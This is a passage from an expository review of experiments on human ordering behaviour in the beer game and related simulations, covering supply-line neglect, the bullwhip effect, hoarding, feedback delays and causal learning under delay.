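A player can count every case and still appear to have a low β. Suppose that deliveries slow down from four weeks to eight. Someone who wants eight cases a week now needs 64 on order instead of 32, so it makes sense to want a longer supply line. The slowdown also makes the actual supply line grow, because unfilled orders pile up at the supplier. If the player's desired supply line rises by 0.66 cases for every case on order, then

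SL* − SL = constant + 0.66 SL − SL = constant − 0.34 SL

This player takes the whole supply line into account, but a researcher who assumes that SL* is fixed will estimate β at 0.34.

Dogan and Sterman, in *When Less Leads to More*, tested this possibility with records from 240 players who knew that customer demand was constant. With the original rule, the median β was 0.16. They then changed the rule so that the desired supply line could grow as deliveries slowed. If players raise their orders in this way, they can exhaust the supplier's stock, which slows deliveries further and leads them to order still more. Dogan and Sterman call this phantom ordering.

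The new rule fitted the players overall no better than the old one, and β was still far below 1. It did help with 16 players whose orders the old rule had matched very poorly. For the 11 of them who weren't running factories, the median R² rose from 28 to 59 percent. Some improvement was likely because these players were chosen for their poor fit, but the fit got significantly worse again when Dogan and Sterman held the expected wait fixed. So phantom ordering probably explains what a few players did, while most did respond too little to the beer on order.

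Players may neglect the supply line for reasons other than ignorance. Croson and colleagues told one group that costs are lowest when everyone counts outstanding orders together with stock and brings the total up to a fixed level. The median β in that group was only 0.10, so players must have misunderstood the advice, found it hard to apply or decided not to follow it.

### Later estimates and other rules

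Later studies also found that β is low. Across four versions of the game, Croson and colleagues found medians between 0.08 and 0.24, compared with 0.30 in Sterman's original data. Estimates for individual players are much less certain. The 95 percent confidence interval for a player's β was typically 0.3 to 0.5 wide, so players with estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 may have the same β.

The rule also assumes that players facing a shortage correct their stock in proportion to the gap. A player who wants 12 cases in stock is 52 short when owing 40 and 22 short when owing ten, so the correction should be more than twice as large in the first case. Oliva and Goncalves (2005), in *Behavioral Causes of Demand Amplification in Supply Chains*, found instead that players limit the size of their corrections and aim for more stock than they need. Ordering this way is more stable than following Sterman's rule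 and keeps the player's own costs down given the information available, but it raises costs for suppliers further up the chain.

In *Do Managers Overreact When in Backlog?*, Oliva and Goncalves report that players order less aggressively when they owe beer than when they have it in stock, and hardly respond to how much they owe. They attribute this to emotional reactions that crowd out careful thought. If they are right, a single α for each player averages over two kinds of behaviour, and the rule misrepresents the weeks when the shortage is worst. But they also found that players neglect the supply line, so this neglect doesn't seem to depend on the exact form of the rule.

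### The best β when teammates play badly

Setting α and β to 1 works well if the whole team does it, but a player whose teammates ignore part of their supply lines may need different values. In *Results of a Beer Game Experiment*, Edali and Yasarcan simulated 520 weeks in which three players used Sterman's average values and the fourth used α = 1 and β = 1. When the fourth player was the wholesaler, the team paid $34,685, compared with $7,320 when the wholesaler used α = 0.09 and β = 0.07. The team's cost was about as high when the distributor or factory set both values to 1, but it made little difference when the retailer did.

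Paine (2021), in *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction*, ran a similar search over 52 weeks. Four average players cost the team $9,978, and improving one player's values reduced this by between 52 percent (the factory) and 86 percent (the retailer). The two searches came to very different conclusions about which values are best:

| Player with improved values | Best α and β in Edali and Yasarcan | Best α and β in Paine |
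|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 0.04 and 0.45 | 0.41 and 0.98 |
| Wholesaler | 0.09 and 0.07 | 0.50 and 1.00 |
| Distributor | 0.52 and 0.95 | 0.09 and 0.78 |
| Factory | 0.95 and 0.78 | 1.00 and 0.05 |

Edali and Yasarcan conclude that the wholesaler should almost ignore the supply line, while Paine concludes that the wholesaler should count all of it. For the factory, their conclusions are nearly reversed. Much of the disagreement probably arises because Edali and Yasarcan set the desired stock to zero and chose the forecasting method in advance, while Paine let the computer choose those as well. Paine's search method can also settle on a good combination and miss a better one.

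Still, Paine's best factory manager is even more aggressive than Grizzly's and pays almost as little attention to the supply line, though with a much higher target. A real player could hardly have worked out this strategy during a game, so the result doesn't show that the Grizzly manager had a good reason for ordering 50 cases. But a low β alone doesn't show that a player made a mistake, because the best β also depends on the player's target and on what the other three players do.

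## Whether overordering is caused by the player or by the game

A wholesaler who orders too much may be reasoning badly, or may be doing as well as anyone could with unreliable partners and little information. As in the dispute over the department store graph, researchers have tried to find out which by changing the task and checking whether people improve. They have removed the players' possible excuses one at a time, including some that real companies could fairly give.

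### Good reasons to amplify orders

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997) argue that rational firms can produce a bullwhip effect. At Hewlett-Packard, resellers' orders to the printer division swung more widely than customers' purchases did, and orders to the integrated circuit division swung more widely still. Lee and colleagues trace the effect to forecasting, batching, pricing and rationing. Some invented numbers show how each of these works:

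- A shop keeps five weeks of expected sales in stock and on order. Weekly sales rise from 100 cases to 110, and the shop expects this to last, so its target rises from 500 cases to 550. It orders 110 cases to replace what it sold and 50 more to reach the target. A 10 percent rise in sales has become a 60 percent rise in orders.
- A shop sells ten cases a week but orders 40 every fourth week to save on delivery charges.
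- A supplier offers a discount, so the shop buys three months' worth and then orders nothing until the beer runs out.
- A supplier has only 100 cases and divides them in proportion to orders. Two shops that need 80 each would get 50 each. If one of them orders 160, it gets 67. If both do, they are back to 50 each, and the supplier sees orders for 320 cases when the shops need 160.

The remedy for overordering depends on its cause. Sterman gives the example of gasoline lines after Superstorm Sandy hit the US East Coast in 2012, when one driver joined a half-mile line with a tank three-quarters full. If such drivers are acting rationally, a limit on purchases should shorten the lines. If they are panicking, a limit may convince more people that gasoline is scarce.

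The rules of the beer game exclude batching, pricing and rationing as causes of amplification, which leaves forecasting. Players in the original game didn't know that demand would double, and some amplification of a surprise like that is unavoidable. In a factory that Sterman simulated, a 20 percent rise in customers' orders led to a 42 percent rise in production starts about four weeks later, even though the factory kept proper account of its unfinished goods. Production then settled smoothly at the new level of demand. Repeated swings and amplification without a surprise are therefore harder to attribute to the game.

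### Telling players what to expect

Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed the forecasting problem by telling 44 business students at the University of Minnesota, in 11 teams, that customers would order between 0 and 8 cases each week, with every number equally likely. They explained this distribution and left it written on the board throughout the game.

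Since the odds never change, a player has no reason to revise the forecast or the target. The best policy is to keep the total of stock and outstanding orders fixed, which soon means ordering whatever the customer has just ordered. If everyone did this, orders would vary no more at the factory than at the shop.

The variance of orders rose at 82 percent of the steps from one player to the next. It was 5.4 times as high at the factory as at the retailer, compared with 5.5 times in Sterman's original games. The comparison is rough, because demand changed every week in the new games and only once in Sterman's, but almost all the amplification seems to have remained. All 44 players responded less to beer on order than to beer in stock.

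### Showing everyone's stock

A player might still complain of not knowing when a supplier was about to run out. In a second experiment, Croson and Donohue gave another 44 students a bar chart of all four inventories, which the computer updated every week. These are the average variances of the players' orders:

| Position | Own stock shown | All stocks shown | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
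| Retailer | 10.7 | 10.1 | 94% |
| Wholesaler | 18.6 | 17.0 | 91% |
| Distributor | 47.8 | 23.2 | 48% |
| Factory | 58.0 | 36.4 | 63% |

The paper may overstate the distributors' improvement. Ratios elsewhere in the paper imply that the distributors' variance started at about 39, in which case 59 percent of it remained.

Even with the chart, 42 of the 44 players still neglected the supply line, giving beer on order less weight than beer in stock. The chart probably helped distributors and factories because they could see a retailer running low and prepare for a large order. Croson and Donohue therefore suggest that companies start by showing the retailer's stock to the factory, and worry less about showing the factory's stock to the retailer. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test sharing in only one direction.

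Sharing sales figures is a less reliable remedy. Gupta, Steckel and Banerji found in *Supply Chain Decision Making* (2004) that faster ordering and delivery improved results in a version of the beer game, while the value of sales data depended on the pattern of demand. When customer demand kept changing along an S-shaped curve, the data could distract players further up the chain.

### A game with nothing to do

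Croson and colleagues went further and removed all uncertainty about customer demand. Customers ordered four cases every week, which the researchers announced and every screen displayed. All the players passed a quiz on the rules, including that demand would stay constant. Each player started with no stock and exactly enough beer on the way. A team whose members all ordered four cases every week would have paid nothing.

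None of the ten teams stayed close to that. After the researchers set aside two extreme teams, the median cost over 48 weeks was $9,151, and the largest weekly order at the factory averaged 215 cases. Variability increased at 79 percent of the steps up the chain.

The only remaining uncertainty was what the other players would do. Several said afterwards that they knew four was the right number but didn't trust their teammates to order it, so they wanted some beer in reserve. Croson and colleagues call the danger that teammates will order some other amount "coordination risk". Players can create some of this risk themselves, because a player who starts with no stock can build a reserve only by ordering extra. The supplier, which has no stock either, immediately falls behind and now has a reason to distrust its customer.

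To reduce the risk, the researchers publicly explained the best ordering rule to another ten teams. A third set of teams didn't hear the rule but started with 12 cases each. These are the medians, again without the extreme teams:

| Condition | Standard deviation of orders | Share of the first row | Team cost | Share of the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant demand announced | 15.7 | | $9,151 | |
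| Best rule also announced | 5.4 | 34% | $3,396 | 37% |
| 12 cases in stock, no rule | 3.8 | 24% | $1,890 | 21% |

The reserve did at least as much good as the explanation. The players who had it did better than the last column suggests. Even if everyone had ordered four cases a week and left the extra beer where it was, storing it would have cost the team $1,152, well over half of what these teams paid. Croson and colleagues compare the reserve to a wide gap between two cars, which lets a driver ease off the gas instead of braking hard when the car in front slows down.

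This is good evidence that the game matters. The teams with 12 cases were no better informed than the first ten, and their players still paid too little attention to beer on order, but they had more room for error. The $9,151 also isn't a fair measure of how badly people order in general, because starting without stock makes every mistake more expensive.

### Teammates who can't make mistakes

If people overordered only because they distrusted their teammates, they should stop when their teammates are completely reliable. To test this, Croson and colleagues teamed each of 40 people with three computer players. They told the participants the best rule and said that the computers would follow it.

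Nine of the 40 people with computer teammates ordered four cases every week. Without five extreme players, the group's median standard deviation of orders was 1.7. The fairest comparison is with the retailers in the all-human teams, who also faced steady orders. For retailers who knew only the demand, the median was 3.9, so the variation among people with computer teammates was 44 percent as large. For retailers who had also heard the best rule, the median was 2.5, and the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 could easily be due to chance.

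The first orders are even harder to explain by distrust. In the original ten teams, 72 percent of players ordered something other than four cases before anything in the game had changed, usually in the first week and usually more than four. Among people with computer teammates, 69 percent did the same, though they had nobody to protect themselves against unless they didn't believe the researchers. Some may have felt that the researchers couldn't want them to type the same number 48 times.

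Croson and colleagues think greater trust worked in another way, by making players calmer about shortages. Each week, a typical player ordered 47 percent of any shortfall in the first ten teams, 28 percent among players who had heard the best rule, and 24 percent among those with computer teammates. Those differences are large enough to matter, but the statistical evidence for them is weak.

### Hoarding

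Some players weren't calm. In one of the extreme teams that Croson and colleagues set aside, the retailer never ordered more than 36 cases a week, but the wholesaler's orders reached 30,000 and the distributor's 20,000. Sterman reports in *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper* that 22 percent of participants in this kind of game placed orders of more than 100 cases, over 25 times the constant customer demand of four.

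*I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here* (Sterman and Dogan, 2015) concludes that 20 percent of the players hoarded. When deliveries faltered, these players placed phantom orders and raised the amount of beer they wanted to keep in stock. Hoarding can be sensible when customers compete for a limited supply, as in the rationing example, but nobody in this game had a competitor.

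An ordering rule with a fixed target accounted for less than 5 percent of the variation in the orders of that wholesaler and distributor, compared with more than 70 percent for a rule that let the target rise during shortages.

Sterman and Dogan speculate that hoarding is an old response to scarcity, and that stress can trigger it even when it makes no sense. We can't tell from the orders whether a player was frightened. The most extreme orders may have a simpler explanation in how the experiment paid players. Each team's bonus depended on its costs relative to the other teams', and the worst team got no bonus however much it lost, so a student whose team was already far behind had little to lose by ordering 30,000 units.

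### Managers and students

Most of these players were students, and experienced managers might do better. Croson and Donohue repeated their first experiment at a meeting of logistics professionals. They discarded one of the five teams because two of its members had colluded. In the other four, the factory's orders had 2.3 times the variance of the retailer's, compared with 5.4 times among the students. Still, 15 of the 16 players gave too little weight to the supply line.

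That is a large improvement, but it comes from only four teams. Many of these people already knew the game and had come to learn how to run it, so their advantage may have come from knowing the game rather than from managing real warehouses. The farm and ranch managers that Turner and colleagues studied did no better than students, and Sterman, who has taught the game for nearly 40 years, reports the same wild swings among students and experienced managers.

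Differences between individuals may matter more than their occupations. Narayanan and Moritz (2015) studied cognitive reflection, the tendency to check one's first answer before accepting it. Teams whose members scored higher on this had lower costs, steadier orders and less amplification. How players think therefore seems to contribute to the result, although people who score well on such tests may also be better with numbers.

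### Practice and discussion

Players might also overorder because they lack practice or a chance to agree on a plan. Wu and Katok (2005) tested both explanations in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect* with 192 people, mostly business undergraduates at Penn State. Customers again ordered between 0 and 8 cases, and each player's screen showed the total amount of beer on order, but the bullwhip effect persisted.

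Before the real game, some participants practised one position for 20 weeks. Others practised running the entire chain, placing every order themselves on four computers, and the rest had no practice. Everyone then had ten minutes to prepare. Half the groups discussed strategy, while members of the other groups had to think alone.

Orders became much steadier when people who had practiced running the whole chain could also talk to their team, but neither practice nor discussion alone eliminated the bullwhip effect. Three of the seven teams that had both came close to a plan in which only the retailer keeps stock. The retailer orders four cases every week and lets its inventory absorb the changes in demand. The wholesaler, distributor and factory order nothing for three, six and nine weeks respectively, until their stock is gone, and then also order four cases a week.

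This takes both understanding and agreement, because someone who has worked only as a distributor is unlikely to think of it, and a distributor who does can't carry it out alone. One player in the same condition made a simpler suggestion, that everyone just pass on the orders they received, but the teammates rejected it. Knowing the textbook rule doesn't help much if the team won't follow it. Edali and Yasarcan found in simulations that the rule may not even be the best choice for a player whose partners order badly.

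So both the players and the game contribute to overordering. Players order too much even when they know the demand, the best rule and exactly what their partners will do, so some of the error is their own. But the same sort of mistake costs far more in a chain where there is no spare stock and partners can't talk to each other. A company that wants steadier orders will probably gain more by changing those conditions than by teaching its managers about the supply line.

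### Whether real industries do this

National statistics seem to fit the laboratory results. US output of materials fluctuates more than output of consumer goods, and Sterman found that oil and gas drilling fluctuates about three times as much as oil and gas production.

A stricter test compares what an industry makes or orders with what it sells. Cachon, Randall and Schmidt did this in 2007 and found that production varies less than sales in many industries. According to Croson and colleagues' summary of the results, the bullwhip effect is most common among wholesalers and in industries where sales don't depend much on the season.

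Seasonal demand makes it worthwhile to smooth production. Suppose a toy company sells 10,000 toys in each of the first three quarters of the year and 70,000 in the last. It can make 25,000 every quarter and store the unsold ones for Christmas, which is cheaper than building a larger factory that stands mostly idle until autumn. The beer game has no seasonal demand, and its factory can brew any amount at no extra cost, so players have no reason to smooth production in this way.

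The answer also depends on how researchers add up the data, as Chen and Lee showed in 2011. For the shop that sells ten cases a week and orders 40 every fourth week, weekly records show steady sales and orders that jump between 0 and 40. Four-weekly records show sales of 40 and orders of 40, so the bullwhip effect disappears from the data, even though the supplier still has to cope with the weekly jumps. Combining data from many firms can have a similar effect, because one firm's surplus may cancel out another's shortage.

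Figures for individual companies avoid that last problem. In quarterly data from 1974 to 2008, the average firm's orders varied more than its demand, and the difference equaled about 16 percent of the total variability of demand. For the median firm it was about 7 percent. The average difference was a third lower after 1994 than before. In Croson and Donohue's first experiment, the variance of orders grew more than fivefold over three steps. The measures aren't directly comparable, but the effect looks much milder in real firms than in the game, perhaps because firms have ordering software, contracts and colleagues they can talk to.

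Smooth production in an ordinary year doesn't show how a firm would react to a shock. In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, shoppers emptied the shelves of toilet paper. Sterman wrote at the time that people were using no more of it than before and that fear of a shortage had created the shortage. But people stuck at home no longer used the toilets at work or school, so many households did need more. Anyone who expected their neighbours to clear the shelves also had a good reason to get there first. Sales figures alone can't separate these motives, because a researcher would also need to know how many rolls each household had when it went out to buy more.

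## How performance changes with longer delays and stronger feedback

Researchers can also deal with unreliable teammates by having one person play the game alone. Every shortage then comes from either the rules or the player's own decisions, and researchers can change one rule at a time to see what causes the shortages.

### An economy with one manager

Sterman designed a game of this kind for the 1989 paper on misperceptions of feedback. Each player runs the sector of an economy that makes capital goods, such as factory machinery. Most orders come from makers of consumer goods, but the sector also needs machines, which it orders from itself. Every two simulated years, the player decides how many machines to order. The score is the average gap between the output the orders call for and the output the sector can produce, so a perfect score is zero.

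The screen displays every quantity in the model, and players can take as long as they like. The only thing they don't know is how much the consumer goods makers will order. Those orders rise from 450 units to 500 in year 4 and then stay there.

A tenth of the machines wear out every two years, so the capacity the economy needs, K, has to cover the 500 units and the replacements:

K = 500 + 0.1K, which gives K ≈ 556

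Capacity starts at 500, so the player has to expand it by only 11 percent. But ordering machines adds to the demand on a sector already short of capacity, and the new machines arrive later. If the sector can fill only half its orders, the machines take twice as long to arrive.

The best possible response restores balance by year 14. Sterman tested 49 people, including MIT students, economists and several company presidents, and only four of them restored it before the game ended in year 72. These averages leave out one extreme player:

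| | Players | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 432 | 19 |
| Largest order | 518 | 260 |
| First peak in capacity | 1,703 | 630 |
| Second peak in capacity | 1,139 | none |

The average score, including the extreme player, was 31 times the lowest possible score, and even the best player scored four times the lowest possible.

One typical player ordered 150 machines in year 4. The order worsened the shortage, so the player ordered more, reaching 500 in year 10. Capacity eventually passed 1,600 units, nearly three times what the economy needed. The player stopped ordering and waited 24 years for the surplus to wear out, then let capacity fall too far and set off another boom.

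Another player's records show how a second boom can start. In year 58, capacity had fallen to 570 and demand was 500. The player ordered 60 machines to replace those about to wear out, which would have worked if demand had stayed at 500. But the order raised demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510. The player had aimed for the current demand and forgotten that ordering replacements would add to it.

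Sterman fitted an ordering rule like the one for the beer game to players' decisions. Players who corrected shortages aggressively and largely ignored machines on order had the worst scores. In simulations, the average player's rule produced large cycles in the original economy, but restored balance quickly and without cycles when the player's orders no longer affected demand or delivery times. People can therefore do much worse in one system than another without reasoning any differently. Sterman removed both effects at once, though, so we can't tell from the simulation how much harm each did.

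More recent experiments also suggest that missing information isn't the main problem. Rahmandad, Denrell and Prelec told people exactly how their choices would affect present and future payoffs (*What makes dynamic strategic problems difficult?*, 2021). Most still settled on mediocre rules by trial and error, while those who systematically worked through the trade-offs between the two did much better.

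### Side effects and their timing

In *A Study on Human Control in Stock-Adjustment Tasks*, Diehl (1989) varied the strength and the delay of a side effect separately. Players adjusted a factory's production over 30 periods to keep its inventory near zero. Production went straight into inventory, but as a side effect it also changed sales, and Diehl told the players the size and delay of that change.

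Suppose the inventory is ten units short. If each extra unit produced raises sales by 0.6 units, the factory has to make 25 more units to gain ten. If each extra unit lowers sales by 0.6 units, the factory needs to make just over six. A player who ignores this side effect will make ten in both cases, which is too few in the first case and too many in the second.

Nine people played all 13 versions. Their scores are the lowest possible cost as a percentage of what they actually paid, so 50 percent means they paid twice as much as necessary:

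| Change in sales per unit produced | No delay | 2 periods | 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 56% | 45% | 44% |
| −0.3 | 57% | 67% | 55% |
| 0 | 70% | | |
| +0.3 | 64% | 57% | 66% |
| +0.6 | 44% | 53% | 49% |

Players did best without a side effect and worst with a strong one, whether it raised or lowered sales. The delay made almost no difference, but with only nine players, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that side effects hurt performance when they raised sales was also weak.

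Özgün and Barlas (2012), in *Effects of Delay, Nonlinearity and Feedback on the Overall Complexity*, found nearly the opposite. Their 24 engineering students played a game in which they ran a T-shirt factory for 40 simulated days and tried to bring its inventory to 200. Eight played versions in which their decisions took between 2 and 11 days to affect production. Another eight played versions with a reinforcing loop between inventory, sales and production, and the last eight played versions in which production responded unevenly to their decisions. Everyone also played a simple version at the beginning and the end.

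Only the delay made people do worse than in the simple game. The length of the delay mattered little when a decision took effect gradually, but mattered more when the whole effect came at once after a wait. When everyone played the simple game again, the people who had practised with delays had not improved, while the other two groups had.

Differences in design help reconcile the two experiments. In Diehl's game, only the side effect was delayed, and players knew how long the delay was, whereas in the T-shirt factory the main effect was delayed and players had to work out the delay themselves. The feedback also differed, because Diehl's side effect applied to every unit produced, while the reinforcing loop in the T-shirt factory had no effect once the inventory reached its target. Players reached that target quickly, so they hardly had to deal with the loop.

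Özgün and Barlas cite Diehl and Sterman's *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making* (1995) as one of the experiments in which longer delays hurt performance and the strength of the feedback mattered. They also cite *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (Atkins, Wood and Rutgers, 2002), which compared ways of presenting results to players. The players' explanations for their decisions showed that they knew what made the task complicated but couldn't cope with it.

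A delay in the main effect can do a lot of harm when people can't see what is pending. *The Tragedy of Overshoots*, by Moxnes, describes an experiment he ran with Jensen in which high school students tried to reach a blood alcohol level of 0.8 grams per litre in a simulator. They overshot it by 86 percent on average, reaching about 1.5. Whether the simulated stomach passed alcohol on quickly or slowly, the students seemed to drink according to how far their current level was from the goal, without accounting for the alcohol still in the stomach.

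Delays can also change which strategy people choose. *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (Rahmandad and Gary, 2020) reports an experiment with a simulated service firm in which longer delays pushed people toward strategies with quick returns, even when slower ones would have paid more. Experienced managers did this too. They were more confident in their initial beliefs than other participants, and did worse than them when the firm didn't work as they expected.

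### Why growth makes delays more costly

Exponential growth is the simplest result of reinforcing feedback. Suppose a new product sells 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 units in its first four quarters. Someone who expects sales to keep rising by 4,000 a quarter will forecast quarterly sales of 24,000 a year from now. If sales keep doubling, they will reach 128,000. Psychologists call the tendency to underestimate such growth exponential growth bias, and Wagenaar and Sagaria published an early study of it in 1975.

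The error depends on both the growth rate and how far ahead a person has to look. This table shows what percentage of actual sales a forecast would reach if it simply repeated the latest increase every quarter:

| Growth per quarter | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 93% | 81% |
| 50% | 89% | 46% | 14% |
| 100% | 75% | 19% | 2% |

These figures are calculated, not experimental. They show that a forecasting habit that is nearly harmless when growth is slow or the wait is short can be disastrous when growth is fast and the wait is long. A company that needs a year to build a factory has to forecast at least four quarters ahead.

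### Launching a product

No product can keep doubling its sales, because it eventually runs out of new customers. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets*, Paich and Sterman (1992) tested whether people could manage a company both while sales grew and when the growth ended. Their 122 participants, mostly business students at MIT, each ran a company for 40 simulated quarters against a single competitor run by a computer. They set the price and a target for production capacity, and capacity took about a year to adjust to the target.

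Sales grow as customers tell others about the product. Once most potential customers own one, sales fall to the level of replacement purchases. Paich and Sterman varied the strength of word of mouth and how often customers replaced the product. Strong word of mouth makes sales rise faster and fall sooner, and a durable product makes them fall further.

One student in the hardest market initially planned to grow at the same pace as everyone else. The student guessed that the whole market would never exceed 300,000 units a quarter, then raised the capacity target to 500,000, 1 million and 1.5 million, each time vowing never to add more. Orders peaked at about 2.7 million in quarter 12, but the student kept raising the target, eventually to 5 million. Capacity peaked in quarter 18, just as orders hit their low point, and accumulated losses reached $475 million.

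Paich and Sterman compared the participants with a simple rule that extended the latest growth rate, corrected for unfilled orders and set prices by adding a fixed margin to costs. The rule didn't account for market saturation, but it still earned more than the participants in 87 percent of the games. The comparison somewhat favored the rule, because the researchers had chosen two of its numbers to maximize profit in these same markets.

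Everyone was supposed to play five times, in markets that differed in word of mouth and replacement. People beat the rule in 17 percent of fifth games, up from fewer than 4 percent of first games, and by the end they earned about 60 percent of what the rule earned. But they improved no more in the difficult markets than in the easy ones.

The players' decisions suggest that they increasingly relied on what they remembered about the size of the market. In the first game, a 10 percent rise in current demand raised the average player's capacity target by about 5 percent. By the fifth game, the same rise raised it by about 3 percent. Players barely responded to the growth rate at any stage. Remembering the market's size helped because the number of potential customers was the same in every game, but it would be a poor guide to launching a different product.

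Prices hardly responded to shortages either. Players often matched the competitor's price cuts even when they had more orders than they could fill. A higher price would have earned them more per unit and slowed the growth they were struggling to keep up with.

### Fishing without competitors

The tragedy of the commons is a well-known explanation for overfishing that doesn't involve misunderstanding. When many boats share the same waters, each owner keeps the profit from an extra catch but bears only a small part of the damage. If this were the whole explanation, a sole owner would build a fleet of the right size.

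In *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) gave each of 83 people exclusive control of a simulated fish stock that nobody had fished before. Most worked in the Norwegian fisheries sector, and they included boat owners, regulators and researchers. On average, they built 60 percent more fishing capacity than was optimal and reduced the fish stock to 15 percent below its optimal level.

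They seemed to follow a simple rule of adding boats as long as profits were growing. This goes wrong because a new fishery is very profitable even as its fish stock shrinks. If the stock grows by 200 tonnes a year and the fleet catches 300, the owner earns money on all 300 tonnes while the stock shrinks by 100. Profits can therefore still be rising when the fleet is already too big.

The players also had uncertain information about how fast the fish reproduced. Some may have needed to reduce the stock a little to learn how it would respond. But uncertainty alone should have led some people to build too few boats, whereas these players consistently built too many.

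Moxnes found a similar bias in an experiment described in *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*. Participants set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had eaten most of the lichen, and all of them allowed too much grazing.

Competition can still make overharvesting worse. *Social Dilemmas are Only Part of the Story to Explain Overharvesting* reports an experiment in which people harvested a resource alone or shared one twice as large with someone else. Most people harvesting alone did not come close to the best strategy, and people overharvested more when they shared. Selfish participants and those who hadn't understood the instructions well did particularly badly in the shared version.

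Moxnes (2023), in *Challenges for sustainability*, attributes overinvestment in resources like these to a habit of waiting to see what happens before acting. In a laboratory experiment, early expert advice helped people manage the resource sustainably. Most of this benefit disappeared when they also received misleading advice that supported waiting.

### Why nobody can draw a curve yet

We can't determine from the existing experiments how much worse people do with each extra week of delay or each increase in the strength of feedback, partly because the answer depends on how researchers measure performance.

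Paich and Sterman divided each player's profit by the profit of their simple rule. These are the averages for the easiest and hardest markets:

| | Easiest market | Hardest market |
|---|---|---|
| Players' profit | $605 million | −$121 million |
| Simple rule's profit | $922 million | $229 million |
| Players' profit as a share of the rule's | 66% | −53% |
| Shortfall | $317 million | $350 million |

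Performance collapsed in the hardest market when measured as a share of the rule's profit. In dollars, the shortfall grew by only about 10 percent, and most of the change in the ratio came from the rule earning much less. Using the ratio makes sense because the same mistake costs more in a larger market, and Paich and Sterman found a similar pattern when they compared profits with sales. However, the curve would be much flatter if it were plotted in dollars.

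Diehl's average scores have a different problem, which is that they barely reflect large differences in cost among the worst games. A game scores 5 percent if it costs 20 times the minimum and 1 percent if it costs 100 times the minimum, and four of the 117 games cost even more than that. Özgün and Barlas instead subtracted the smallest possible error from each player's error, so their results aren't comparable with either of the others.

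The experiments also tested few people or few conditions. Özgün and Barlas used eight delays, but only eight people played those versions. Paich and Sterman had many more players but did not vary the delay. The effect of combining a long delay with strong feedback is especially uncertain. The arithmetic of growth suggests that each should make the other more harmful, but Diehl's players showed no clear sign of this. To settle the question, researchers would need to test many more people on every combination of several delays and feedback strengths, delaying the main effect of each person's decisions.

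## Tracing an outcome to an action after a delay

To learn from an outcome, a person has to judge whether their own action caused it, and how strongly. Beer game players who blamed their customers for a surplus got this wrong. But the game has four players and several delays, so it is hard to say where their reasoning failed. Psychologists study the same judgment in much simpler tasks, such as pressing a button and watching for a light.

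### How strongly an action causes an outcome

An outcome that follows an action might have happened anyway. Someone who takes a medicine and then has pain needs to know how often they have pain without it. Psychologists measure the difference as contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

In *Causal learning with delays up to 21 hours*, Zhang and Rottman (2023) used these numbers for 16 days on which a person did or didn't take a medicine:

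| | Pain | No pain |
|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 6 days | 2 days |
| Didn't take it | 2 days | 6 days |

The person had pain on 6 of the 8 days with the medicine (0.75) and on 2 of the 8 days without it (0.25), so ΔP is 0.5. If the two rows were swapped, ΔP would be −0.5 and the medicine would seem to prevent pain. A value of 0 means the action makes no difference. The maximum, +1, means the outcome always occurs with the action and never without it, and the minimum, −1, means the reverse.

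ΔP can still mislead. If this person took the medicine mainly on days when they had lifted something heavy, the lifting might explain the pain.

People are good at judging how much an action affects an outcome when the outcome comes at once. *Context and Time in Causal Learning* (Msetfi, Wade and Murphy, 2013) describes an experiment by Wasserman and others in which people rated 25 different contingencies. The ratings correlated at 0.97 with ΔP, the difference the action makes to the probability of the outcome.

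### How a delay corrupts the count

Suppose you press a button every other minute for 20 minutes, and eight of your ten presses make a light come on. The light never comes on for any other reason. If it comes on immediately, ΔP is 0.8.

Now suppose that some of the lights come on a minute late. Someone who keeps a count minute by minute will make two errors for each late light. They record a press that failed, and in the next minute they record a light that came on without a press:

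| Lights that come late | Minutes with a press that had a light | Minutes without a press that had a light | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 | −0.8 |

The button works equally well in all three rows. But it seems to have no effect when half the lights come on late, and it seems to keep the light off when all of them come on late.

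You could avoid this by attributing any light in the two minutes after a press to that press. This works here because nothing else turns the light on. If something else did, a longer window would also include lights the button didn't cause. *Rational Causal Induction From Events in Time* (Gong, Pacer and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single record of three possible causes and five outcomes can produce quite different tables, depending on how the time is divided. Without some idea of how long the effect takes, there is no correct way to divide it.

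### Delays of a few seconds

In a well-known experiment published by Shanks, Pearson and Dickinson in 1989, people pressed a button and judged how strongly this made a triangle light up on a computer screen. The probability of the triangle lighting up was 0.75 higher when they pressed the button than when they didn't (ΔP = 0.75), and the delay ranged from 0 to 16 seconds. According to Msetfi and colleagues, a two-second delay significantly lowered people's ratings, and people no longer saw any causal link when the delay was longer than four seconds. Other summaries say people stopped seeing a link beyond two seconds.

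Part of that drop may have been justified. Gong and colleagues point out that in some early experiments, including this one, a press had no effect if the light from an earlier press had not yet come on. The button therefore worked less often for people who kept pressing during a long delay. People also pressed less when the delay was long, which gave them less evidence.

Greville and Buehner (2012), in *Assessing Evidence for a Common Function of Delay in Causal Learning*, ran a similar task in which each press had its own 50 or 75 percent chance of lighting the triangle, after 0, 2 or 5 seconds, depending on the button. The triangle also lit up by itself at a random moment in every ten-second period. After two minutes with each button, the 91 Cardiff University students rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100.

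Ratings of both kinds of button fell as the delay grew. The difference between the two ratings also shrank, so a delay made it harder to tell a good button from a mediocre one. The students still pressed less often when they had to wait, so having less evidence may explain some of these effects.

In a second experiment, the students watched three hands pressing three buttons and had to say which button was lighting the triangle. They could watch for as long as they liked. When the delays were longer, they took more time but were less accurate. Less evidence can't explain this result, because the students didn't control the presses.

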